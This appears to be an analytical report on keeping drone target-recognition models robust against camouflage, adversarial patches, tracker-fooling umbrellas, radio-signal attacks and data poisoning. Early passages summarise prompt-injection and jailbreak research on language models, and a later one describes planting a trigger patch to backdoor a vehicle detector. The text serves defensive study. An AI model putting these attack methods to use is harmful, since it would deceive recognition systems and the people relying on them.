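Attackers who adapt to a retrained model are still a problem. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other. The defender resisted new attacks much better than models trained in other ways, but attackers who adapted to it still succeeded more often than a fixed list of prompts did. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that an attacker learns from every failed attempt, while a static defence does not improve. That is a good reason to update the defence, but it doesn't show which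 side would win once both are learning.

*AutoDojo* (2026) is more pessimistic. It tests defences against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. If developers retrain a detector on AutoDojo's attacks, AutoDojo runs again and searches for attacks that get past the new version. The paper considers this a hard position for any detector because "the attacker always moves last". The strongest defences it tested restricted which sources the agent could use for the details of its actions, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. A rough equivalent for a drone would be a rule that a label alone can't trigger a strike. This would limit the harm from decoys, but it wouldn't help the drone find a hidden truck.

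Somebody attacking a chatbot can try a new prompt seconds after the developers update it, but a truck keeps its paint for weeks, and drones with newer software may fly over it in that time. If Ukraine can update its software in a week and a Russian unit needs a month to repaint its fleet, the software will usually be newer than the paint. AutoDojo's argument applies fully only if the enemy can change its disguise faster than engineers can change the model, for instance by putting a different net over the truck each morning.

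### Repeated rounds against image models

The experiment closest to the drone problem tested adversarial patches against YOLOv10, a fast detector of the kind that could run on a drone. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made patches that hid people from the detector, retrained the detector on them, then made new patches against the retrained version, repeating this for five rounds. They compared training on only the latest patches with training on all patches so far.

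Training on a single new patch each round worked poorly. The detector's average precision was 59% on ordinary pictures and 52% with plain grey squares over some of the people, since any square hides part of a person. With the computed patches, it was about ten points lower than with the grey squares, averaged over all the rounds. When the researchers made three new patches a round but trained only on those, the detector resisted the newest type but got worse at resisting the previous one. Training on all the earlier patches removed that problem.

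Even then, the next round of patches hurt the detector's performance, and retraining only partly restored it. The researchers concluded that this kind of training is not enough by itself. A new patch took about three and a half hours to compute on one high-end gaming graphics card, so an attacker with access to the model could easily keep pace with weekly updates. Printing the patch and getting it to work outdoors would be harder. The researchers pasted their patches onto digital pictures and never tested them on vehicles.

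When the detector in the contest trained on all earlier patches, patches from later rounds tended to degrade 21 other, unhardened detectors more than earlier patches did, though the trend was uneven. If the same happened in war, one manufacturer's good update could push the enemy towards patterns that work better against other manufacturers' drones.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper loss of old defences. They introduced four kinds of attack, one after another, to a model that sorted pictures into ten categories. After training on the second attack, the model classified 54.5% of pictures correctly under it. After further training on the third attack alone, accuracy under the second fell to 11%, so an enemy who noticed such a drop could go back to the earlier attack.

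Most of this loss was avoidable. When Dai and colleagues mixed earlier attacks into each update and penalised the model when an attack shifted its scores, accuracy under the second attack was about 62% after the same step. Such an update took around three hours, while training a new model on all four attacks from scratch took 13 to 61 hours. Updates that include old examples can therefore still be quick, provided someone has kept those examples.

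But the updated model was right only 35% of the time when the attacker could choose whichever of the four known attacks worked best on each picture. The best model trained from scratch was right 37% of the time. An army that has countered four tricks separately may still be vulnerable to an enemy who picks among them.

### One trick or a whole family

Whether a fix generalises depends mainly on how much the new training examples vary. Suppose engineers retrain a model on trucks that all have the same black-and-white stripes. The network can easily reduce its error by counting those stripes as evidence for "truck". If it does, it will detect striped trucks but still depend on paint, so a truck painted with swirls may fool it.

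Now suppose the training examples include stripes, swirls, spots and blotches in many colours, along with correctly labelled painted walls and civilian vans. No single pattern predicts the right label, so the network can reduce its error only by relying more on features the trucks share, such as the wheels, the shape of the cab and the shadow on the road. A new paint scheme is then less likely to fool it.

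Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested something close to this on military vehicles. They trained a model on 360 pictures of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision was 86.6% on similar pictures and 56.8% on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The researchers then used an image-editing AI to add camouflage to the training pictures and retrained. In a second version, they first tuned the editing AI on a few real examples of each type of camouflage:

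| Real test photographs | No camouflage in training | Generated camouflage | Generated after tuning on real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 54.1% | 74.2% | 68.9% |
| Netting | 60.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4% | 70.9% | 76.5% |
| All camouflaged vehicles | 56.8% | 69.9% | 67.5% |

Multi-spectral camouflage is a covering meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The editing AI produced convincing branches and nets but poor multi-spectral camouflage, presumably because it had seen few pictures of it. Training on these poor imitations lowered the score on real multi-spectral camouflage. Tuning the editor on just 14 pairs of pictures turned the loss into a small gain. Using a larger share of generated pictures then raised the score to 79.8%, but reduced the improvement on foliage and netting.

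The researchers also trained the model on pictures of vehicles partly covered by plain black bars, which don't resemble camouflage. This raised the overall score to 62.6%, a bit less than half as much as the realistic pictures raised it. So part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles, however they were covered, and the rest required examples that resembled the actual disguise.

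This suggests a way around the shortage of pictures of striped trucks. Engineers could use a few dozen good photographs to tune an image editor, then use it to add stripes, swirls and designs that no crew has tried yet to the vehicles in thousands of old training pictures. But Stein and colleagues used close-up photographs taken from the ground, and their model mainly had difficulty telling similar vehicles apart. A drone often has to detect a vehicle from above and far away, with a much smaller model. Also, nobody in their experiment changed the camouflage in response.

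Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on the basic operations that jailbreaks combine, instead of on complete jailbreaks. The defence kept the success rates of four unfamiliar types of attack below 10%, but the benefit varied with how closely the training attacks resembled the new ones in meaning.

Retraining against one trick can leave a model open to close variants of it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), researchers trained spam filters to resist a computed string of text at the end of a message. The larger filters also resisted a string placed slightly earlier, but none reliably resisted one at the beginning, which a person would probably consider the same trick. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reanalysed data from such filters, found that training against a weaker attack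 never brought the success rate of a stronger one down to 10%, whatever the size of the model.

Engineers can also target features the enemy can't easily change. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attackers could get past many of the defences it tested if they knew how those defences worked. Defences that target features common to nearly all computed patches, such as dense, irregular detail, were among those that held up better. An attacker who removes that detail also weakens the patch. Paint has no such feature, because a crew can make it as plain or as busy as it likes.

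Whether an update fixes one trick or a family of related tricks can matter more than how quickly it arrives. Suppose the success rates are the same invented ones as before, 70% while the model works and 20% while it is deceived, and the defender takes three weeks to respond. If each fix covers only one paint pattern and enemy crews take a week to repaint, average success is (1 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.20) / 4, or about 33%. If the fix covers paint in general and the enemy needs 12 weeks to find a different kind of disguise, the average is 60%. To reach 60% with the narrow fix, the defender would have to respond in about two days.

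Engineers can check whether retraining has removed a weakness or only countered the last trick before the enemy finds out. For instance, a team could retrain a model on only the striped trucks and test it on the ones with swirls. If the model misses the trucks with swirls, it has probably learned just one pattern, and the next new design may well fool it. If it finds them, the result is encouraging, but two designs from the same few weeks are a small sample of what a crew might paint next.

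## How much robustness can be built in before fielding?

The best argument for hardening is that, unlike retraining, it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the enemy has deceived the model. If engineers have made the model rely less on paint, it will find some disguised trucks on the first day, including ones that no analyst would have reported. This matters most to an army that is bad at spotting its own failures. Hardening also protects drones that can't receive updates.

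Every method of hardening has a price, though, in accuracy, data or computing.

### Training on attacks that nobody has used yet

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own network as they train it. For each batch of training pictures, a computer finds the pattern that most increases the network's error, within limits such as the size of a patch. It adds the pattern to the pictures, keeps the correct labels and adjusts the network's weights. It then repeats the process with a new pattern computed against the adjusted network. The aim is to minimise the largest error that an allowed pattern can cause, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error on unaltered pictures.

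Adversarial training often makes a model worse at ordinary pictures. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites one such method for object detectors that lowered mean average precision on unaltered pictures by 36%, and another that needs a lot of data and requires training the model from scratch. When Wang, Lau and colleagues tried adversarial training on their own small set of aerial pictures, it was unstable and gave bad results in every test. An army that uses it may detect ordinary trucks less accurately in exchange for protection against a printed pattern the enemy may never use.

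Training on varied synthetic data is a gentler method. Engineers alter existing pictures, for instance by adding fog, snow or poor light, and keep the labels, so nobody has to label anything new. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, generated camouflage helped a model deal with real camouflage. Variety alone does less against computed patterns. Wang and colleagues measured a model's average confidence that a car was present, where 0.50 is the usual threshold for reporting one. Adding weather to the training pictures raised confidence from 0.18 to 0.36 when the car carried a patch made for an earlier version of the model. When the attacker had computed the patch against the finished model, confidence rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. Both averages stayed below the threshold.

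### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within stated limits can alter the model's output by more than a known amount. In randomised smoothing, one such defence, the software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority answer or the middle value. A slight change to the original picture makes little difference to the noisy copies as a group, so engineers can calculate how big a change would be needed to change the result. The proof covers every pattern within the limits, including ones nobody has thought of, which testing cannot do.

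Wang and colleagues call this impractical for object detection because it takes thousands of runs per frame. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 1,000 runs take 10 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres.

The limits are also poorly suited to paint. Smoothing guards against small changes to the picture, while new paint changes every visible pixel of a truck by a large amount. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence against patches, blanks out different parts of the picture so that some versions leave out the patch. According to Wang and colleagues, it fails if there are several patches or one large one. A truck painted with stripes from end to end is in effect one very large patch.

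### A Jeep in the desert

Earlier evidence suggested that armies might not need such expensive defences, because computed patterns worked poorly outdoors. In a 2022 RAND study, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a photographer filmed it by drone from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep in some runs and laid them on the ground along its route in others. They then ran three recognition models, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures, on the video.

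The tests favoured the attackers, who knew each model completely and had computed the patches against it. When they pasted the patches into digital pictures, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. Outdoors, the effect depended on the drone's altitude. At about 100 feet (30 metres), for example, the models mistook the Jeep for two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly, and the patches stopped working.

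The trial was rough. None of the models had a "Jeep" category, one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch, and the study gives no detection rates for the outdoor runs. But the explanation is convincing, because a patch that is 60 pixels wide from 50 feet is only 15 pixels wide from 200 feet and has lost most of its detail.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a moving vehicle couldn't usefully carry such patches, but they were considering surveillance aircraft at around 25,000 feet. A strike drone gets close enough for the patches to matter, but only at the end of its flight. At 20 metres a second, it crosses the last 30 metres in a second and a half, and by then it has normally locked on. Small computed patches therefore look like a weak defence against a drone that recognises trucks from several hundred metres away. Broad stripes of paint remain visible from much further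 off, so the Jeep trial provides little evidence about them.

Because a patch's effect depends on its size, RAND also suggested having the software analyse each picture at several scales, preferably with a separate model for each, and compare the results. A patch that fools the model at one scale will probably fail at another, and the disagreement can alert a human. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this defence.

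The extra computing needed to process a picture at several sizes depends on whether the software shrinks or enlarges it. If the work is proportional to the number of pixels, adding a half-size and a quarter-size copy takes only about 31% more computing (1/4 + 1/16). But a distant truck 20 pixels long shrinks to five pixels in the smallest copy, too few to be much use. Doubling the picture's width and height may help with distant trucks, but it quadruples the work on a chip that may already need its full 33 milliseconds for each frame.

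RAND also tried a more drastic form of preprocessing, shuffling the pixels in a way the attacker couldn't easily copy. This made attacks much less effective, but it also reduced the image classifier's accuracy by 20%, because such networks depend on neighbouring pixels staying together.

### A patch that worked on a car roof

Wang and colleagues got a different result at closer range. They printed a patch, stuck it to the roof of a car and filmed the car with a fixed camera looking down on a side street. An undefended model's confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01. The attack needed no special knowledge, since models of the kind it targeted are often freely available.

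ARMOR is a defence for people who have only a few hundred labelled pictures. The model first trains on ordinary pictures from the site. For the second stage, the software blacks out everything outside the boxes that people have drawn around the cars, and puts a patch of random coloured noise on each car. This pushes the model to rely on the car instead of the road around it, and to tolerate a patch in the middle of the roof. For the third stage, the software mixes the original backgrounds back in, because a model trained only on blacked-out pictures starts to detect cars that aren't there.

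The researchers trained on 780 pictures of the side street and kept 63 for testing. These are the average confidence scores, compared with ordinary training on the same site:

| Test | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch made for the original model | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital patch made for the finished model | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a car roof | 0.38 | 0.75 |
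| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

This is a large gain for a small loss on ordinary pictures of the same street. It required no extra labels, because the software reused the boxes people had already drawn. ARMOR also worked on 541 pictures of a car park taken from a moving drone, where confidence was 0.90 without a patch and 0.71 with the hardest one. It even helped a 5-megabyte network, which is small enough for many cheap drones. That network's confidence was 0.68 with or without a patch made for a larger model.

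The drawback is clearer in the tests with toy cars, which the researchers used because driving real cars fast in a small space would have been dangerous. Motion blur lowered the ARMOR-trained model's confidence in cars without patches to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the model with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR had taught the model to depend on how a sharp, stationary car looks. Pictures from a strike drone are often blurred, so an army would want blurred vehicles in the training set before it used this method.

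The researchers also did not test a vehicle painted all over. ARMOR makes a network depend less on the background and more on the object, which protects well if the enemy alters a square on the roof. But stripes all over a truck change the look of the object itself. Training a network with random noise on car roofs may not prepare it for that, though engineers could presumably train it with large painted designs instead.

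A determined attacker could also do better than the table shows. After trying several versions of the attack, the researchers lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. That attacker knew the defence and had the trained weights, which an enemy could get only by stealing the model or extracting it from a captured drone.

### Umbrellas against tracking drones

Software that follows a chosen target, as terminal guidance does, has a different weakness. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person at a constant distance by drawing a box around the person and trying to keep the box the same size. The researchers printed umbrellas with a computed pattern that makes the tracking software shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. The drone reacts as if the person were moving away and flies closer.

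With full knowledge of the tracking software, the attack succeeded every time against the two trackers for which researchers had designed an umbrella that kept working as the drone got closer. For safety, a person carried the drone by hand in these tests, moving forward until the tracker's box around the target returned to its original size. From starting distances of 6 to 12 metres, this brought the drone to within half a metre of the target.

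Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones whose software they hadn't seen, ten times each. Two small models, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but in 60% of flights it came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun. Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, possibly because its pattern looks a bit like a standing person.

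A truck crew does not want to draw a strike drone closer, but the experiment matters to them because it shows that a printed pattern can move the point a tracker follows without changing any label. A patterned panel mounted away from the cab might therefore shift where the drone hits, though the researchers did not test this. The umbrellas worked well up to about 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40, which roughly agrees with RAND's 100 feet. At such short range, a fast drone has little time to veer off course before it hits.

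Hardening is less advanced for trackers than for detectors. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence designed for trackers. One defence cleans up each picture by repeated calculation, but it is too slow for a drone. A drone is more likely to lose its target if its software falls behind.

### Does a disguised vehicle appear every 3.3 seconds?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND thought video would defeat even a pattern that works. If the pattern hides a vehicle in 99% of frames, a model processing 30 frames a second still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They considered this enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to track the vehicle.

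A note in the study says it assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If that's true, hiding is very unlikely to work for long. With a 99% chance of going undetected in each frame, at 30 frames per second, the chance of staying hidden is about 5% for ten seconds and about one in 8,500 for 30 seconds.

But consecutive frames show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle, light and distance, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. RAND's own trial supports this, because whether the patches worked depended on altitude, which barely changes between frames. Suppose the result changes at most once every two seconds. The vehicle still shows up 1% of the time, but the average wait rises from 3.3 seconds to 200. A truck travelling at 15 metres a second would cover 3 kilometres in that time. Once the model detected the truck, however, it would probably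 keep detecting it for two seconds, which is much easier to act on than a detection in a single frame.

Acting on single frames also creates false alarms. If the model wrongly reports a truck in 1% of frames of empty road, these false detections will be as frequent as detections of the real truck. Requiring three detections in a row would reduce independent false alarms to about one every nine hours, but it would filter out detections of RAND's vehicle just as effectively. The algorithm would have to link isolated detections that lie along a plausible route, as real ones would and most false ones wouldn't.

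Xie and colleagues provide newer evidence on how long errors last. A tracker uses the target's initial appearance to find it in each later frame, so they describe its output as inherently consistent over time. They tested a defence that checks the tracker's last ten bounding boxes for suspicious changes. It raised the alarm in 61% of cases with their basic attack pattern, but in only 2.8% after they adjusted the pattern to keep the boxes consistent.

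Object detectors did better. Another defence, which compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate detector, still raised the alarm in 52% of cases. Xie and colleagues attribute many of these alarms to the difficulty of fooling a detector across many frames and videos. But an ordinary umbrella set it off 66% of the time, so the alarm would be hard to trust. RAND's assumption therefore looks wrong for trackers. For detectors, video probably does help the defender, but the figure of 3.3 seconds is much too optimistic.

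### Adding another kind of sensor

A printed patch designed for an ordinary camera shouldn't fool a radar or a radio receiver, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors. They warn against using a simple majority vote, citing an Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across an Arizona road at night in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three systems failed to identify her, so a majority vote would also have missed her.

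The car's software made this worse. It reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. RAND's preferred design keeps one continuous record of each object, whatever its current label, and adds each new sensor reading to it. A drone built this way could keep following a vehicle whose label from the camera changed from truck to bush to nothing, while the thermal camera still detected a warm engine.

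Other sensors may also be vulnerable if a neural network interprets their data. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) studied ground stations that detect drones by their radio signals. The station turns the signal into a picture of frequency against time, and an object detector draws boxes around each drone's transmissions. The researchers computed a weak radio signal that an operator could transmit alongside the drone's own signal to hide the drone. In the digital tests, the added signal had at most about a tenth of the power of the drone's own.

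Researchers trained five detectors, four from the YOLO family, on the signals of four types of DJI drone. They then transmitted an attack signal through the air from 3, 5 and 7 metres to hide one type, the Mavic 2 Zoom. Without the attack, the detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the Mavic's transmissions. With it, they missed at least 99% in 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, and never less than 71.5%. The detectors still found most signals from the other drones, so an operator might not suspect anything. Random noise of similar strength had almost no effect in digital tests.

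These tests took place in an office, with the drones switched on but not flying. Some attacks also failed in the digital tests, where two of the detectors still recognised the Mavic Pro well. Gazit and colleagues recommend adversarial training and searching for unusual radio signals, but tested neither defence.

A weaker form of RAND's argument still holds. None of these experiments fooled two different kinds of sensor at once, and a crew that has to hide from both an ordinary camera and a thermal one needs two disguises that work together. But a second sensor adds weight and cost to every drone, including those that never encounter deception, and the maker of a cheap guidance module can't absorb much of either.

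### What DARPA has tried

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2019) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack and to evaluate them in realistic scenarios.

DARPA's GARD programme produced Armory, a testbed where researchers can run their defences against known attacks under varied conditions (DARPA, 2021). It also extended an existing software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which engineers can use to attack and defend their own models. The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. Matt Turek of DARPA told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The tools make it easier to compare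 defences, but engineers can't tell from a good testbed score how a hardened drone would perform in a war.

In its description of the successor programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), DARPA itself says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". SABER will create a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones in field exercises lasting at least seven days.

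The exercises should answer several questions that the published experiments leave open. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attackers will have to deal with several sensors, including a colour and a thermal camera on the drone. Their access to information about the system will range from full to almost none, and they can combine printed patches with hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA will also track the computing power they use. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said that people had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and training data around it.

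SABER won't develop the defences, however. DARPA told bidders that it wants to assess vulnerabilities and "is not interested in defense", though the red team will share its findings with the people who run the vehicles.

SABER has barely begun. DARPA has published its aims, rules and schedule, but apparently no test results. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but SAM Daily's contract notice *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems to 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company that will develop physical attacks, announced a $4 million contract in May. The schedule allows four months for planning and nine for ground vehicles before the drone exercises, which would therefore start around March 2027 if work began in February 2026. Much of the work is secret and DARPA has to approve any publication,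 so outsiders may never see the most useful numbers.

### Do hardening and updating compete?

If hardening means doing more work on every frame, such as analysing each picture at several scales or processing a second camera's images, it takes up capacity on the drone's chip that the manufacturer could have used for a larger network. That capacity is taken up for the life of the drone, whether or not the enemy ever tries to deceive it.

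Hardening through training, by contrast, need not make the finished network larger. The training can also use the same labelled pictures as updating, so ARMOR's stages could in principle become a routine part of each update. But the engineers' time is still limited, and a hardened model needs careful testing on plain and blurred vehicles to find out what performance it has lost.

Hardening is worth the delay if it slows the enemy's next countermeasure enough to compensate. In the earlier invented case, the enemy needs six weeks to find a new trick and the defender needs three to respond. If hardening adds three days to each response, it must add about six days to the enemy's search to break even. If it also lowers the success rate of undeceived drones from 70% to 68%, it must add nearly two weeks.

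There is some evidence that hardening a model could slow attackers down. When Wang and colleagues attacked ARMOR, they did better starting from scratch than from a patch that had worked on the original model. An enemy would therefore have less use for its old patterns after each hardened update. But they measured confidence rather than the time an attacker needs, and nobody seems to have measured how many extra days or weeks crews with paint would need to fool a hardened model.

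Hardening and speed conflict most over the first version. In the earlier invented examples, the fast updater averaged 53% success, and the system that was both hardened and fast averaged 56%. Suppose drones succeed 20% of the time until they get a recognition model. If the army delayed the first model by one week to harden it, the higher success rate would make up for the delay after about three months of use. A six-month delay would take more than six years to make up, so the army would do better to field the unhardened version and add the hardening in a later update.

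## What can go wrong when an update is barely tested?

An army that fields a rough model and improves it later relies on its updates not to make things worse. Neither side in Ukraine seems to have published an account of an update that degraded a recognition model. The best-documented failures come from other software, such as a missile-defence system and a security program that crashed millions of computers.

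### A better score can hide a worse model

Retraining can make a model lose a skill it had before, which is called a regression, because the network uses the same weights for every object. If the new pictures mostly show striped military trucks and include few civilian lorries, the updated model may mistake lorries with bold markings for military trucks, much as Marijan warned.

Here are some invented results for 1,000 vehicles on a road that soldiers and civilians share:

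| Vehicles | Number | Old model labels "military truck" | New model labels "military truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain military trucks | 80 | 64 | 62 |
| Striped military trucks | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Civilian lorries | 900 | 9 | 36 |

An engineer who tested only on military vehicles would see detection rise from 68% to 78% and release the new model. But 36 of the 114 vehicles it marked as military, or about 32%, would be civilian lorries, up from 12% with the old model. The engineer would get little warning from overall accuracy, which would fall only from 95.9% to 94.2% because most of the traffic is civilian lorries that both models correctly leave unmarked.

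Dai and colleagues avoided most of the regression in their experiment by mixing earlier attacks into each update, and mixing in old pictures of civilian lorries should help in the same way here. The validation set also needs plenty of civilian vehicles, with a minimum score for each type so that gains on one can't hide losses on another. A quicker check is to run both versions on last week's footage and have a person look only at the boxes that one version drew and the other didn't. In the invented example, the new model would draw at least 39 new boxes, 27 of them around civilian lorries, and a reviewer would notice this within minutes.

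### The Patriot fix that arrived a day late

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where to look for it next. The prediction became less accurate the longer the computer ran. Israeli data showed that the search area shifted by 20% after eight hours, which implied a shift of 50% after about 20 hours, enough to lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and by then the search area was about 687 metres off.

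An earlier update helped cause the problem. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the clock error should have been harmless, because the computer needed only the time between two radar pulses and the same error in both would cancel out. Programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles then added a more accurate way to convert the clock's time. The software needed it in about half a dozen places, but they left it out of some. As a result, the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

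The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released a correction five days later, but the correction didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the ten-day delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. An over-the-air update could have avoided most of that delay. However, crews also had to shut a Patriot down for at least an hour or two to install each new version, and the Army changed the software six times during the conflict.

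A clear message to crews would have been even quicker. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock, so crews could have avoided the error by restarting every few hours. On 21 February the Army warned them that "very long run times" could shift the search area, but it didn't tell them how long was too long. GAO found that officials had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and had not used the Israeli data to work out the limit.

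American commanders had also decided not to attach data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and the fault showed up in their data. An army worried about disturbing a working system can leave its engineers without the data they need to fix it.

An incomplete update made the error harmful, and the next update came too late to correct it, which suggests that updates need both speed and caution. Earlier delivery might not have saved the soldiers, though, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

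### Versions that don't fit together

A similar mismatch can arise when different parts of a system come from different manufacturers. Ukraine's decentralised purchasing helped units get new equipment quickly, but by 2025 it had produced "a zoo of incompatible systems", according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). According to the same article, a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in 2022 before it was replaced, and only four to six weeks by early 2025.

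Faster updates leave more versions in use at once. If a unit keeps 12 weeks' worth of drones in storage and the factory installs a new model every week, the unit could have a dozen versions on its shelves, some of which might not work with the latest ground station.

Two US Navy tests in 2025 show what can happen when software from different companies fails to work together. In July, off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

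A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The source did not blame a recent update. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety, and a Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

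An update can lead operators to make mistakes even when all the software works together. A pilot who knows that a model misses trucks under trees will probably search the treeline by eye. If an update fixes that weakness but makes the model less reliable at dusk, the pilot may keep checking the trees and still trust the model at dusk.

The pilot's screen should therefore show which version is running, and each update should come with a short note on what has got better and worse. The note has to be specific. A pilot can act on "misses about half of all trucks after sunset", but "reduced performance in low light" is too vague, as the Patriot warning was. Manufacturers could also make the drone check before take-off that its software versions match, though a strict check might ground usable drones during an attack.

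### When the enemy supplies the training pictures

Russian soldiers decide what Ukrainian drones film over Russian positions. This lets Russia try data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in the other side's training data. Nobody seems to have documented a successful case in Ukraine, but researchers have tried it on military vehicles.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a small colourful patch in a corner of some of the training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck", to teach the model that anything in a picture with the patch was a military truck. An enemy could then display the patch to make the model mislabel a car or a tank.

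The attack worked best when the researchers poisoned 40% of the pictures. One model then mislabelled 52% of the test objects as the researchers intended. But its score on ordinary pictures, which reflects both missed objects and false reports, fell from 94% to about 72%, so a competent tester would probably have noticed. When the researchers poisoned 20% of the pictures, a newer model never mislabelled more than 10% of objects as intended.

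The models often mislabelled objects just as frequently in clean pictures as in those with the patch, so Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels, rather than the patch, caused most of the errors. This suggests that hidden triggers may be less of a concern than errors introduced by hurried labelling.

Russian truck crews may be able to corrupt Ukrainian training data without access to it, by fooling the analysts who label it. If an inflatable tank looks real enough, an analyst will label it "tank", and retraining will make the model more likely to mistake the next one for a real tank. RAND's argument that every false alarm provides a useful training example holds only if somebody realises it was a false alarm. Footage of a strike can expose a decoy, since an inflatable tank doesn't burn like a real one, but most vehicles in drone footage aren't hit.

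An enemy can also mislead a model whose labels are all correct. Suppose every Russian truck in an area carries a white tarpaulin for a month. A model retrained on pictures from that month may learn to rely on the tarpaulin. The crews could then move the tarpaulins from their trucks to wrecks. Researchers have poisoned models that sort whole images by subtly changing correctly labelled pictures, and they altered far fewer pictures than in this experiment. Liezenga and colleagues consider the transfer of such methods to object detectors a potentially major risk.

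Small, fast updates are easier to poison than a large archive. Russia would have to supply 2 million pictures to control 40% of Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames, but only 800 to control the same share of an update trained on 2,000 new pictures. If engineers mixed those 2,000 with 18,000 older ones, even an entirely misleading new batch would make up only 10% of the total. Mixing offers less protection for a new type of target, though, because everything the model learns about that type comes from the new pictures.

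The AutoDetect software can help find poisoned pictures. It uses a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds a strange patch badly, and the software flags pictures with an unusually large error in one small area. On the military pictures it scored 0.94, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of clean and poisoned pictures.

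However, it barely detected patches 10 or 15 pixels wide in pictures 320 pixels across. The researchers doubt that such small patches matter much, but when they poisoned 30% of the pictures, a 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate against the newer model. They added every patch digitally, and most of their vehicle pictures were taken from ground level.

False alarms would be another problem. AutoDetect was 95% accurate on everyday photographs, half of which contained a patch. Suppose it misjudged 5% of both clean and poisoned pictures, and an army used it on 100,000 pictures of which 1,000 were poisoned. It would flag 950 poisoned pictures and 4,950 clean ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. On a battlefield, many of the false alarms would probably be pictures of zebra stripes or improvised armour, which engineers need for retraining. Deleting flagged pictures automatically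 would therefore be a mistake, and a person would have to check them.

### Attacks on the update channel

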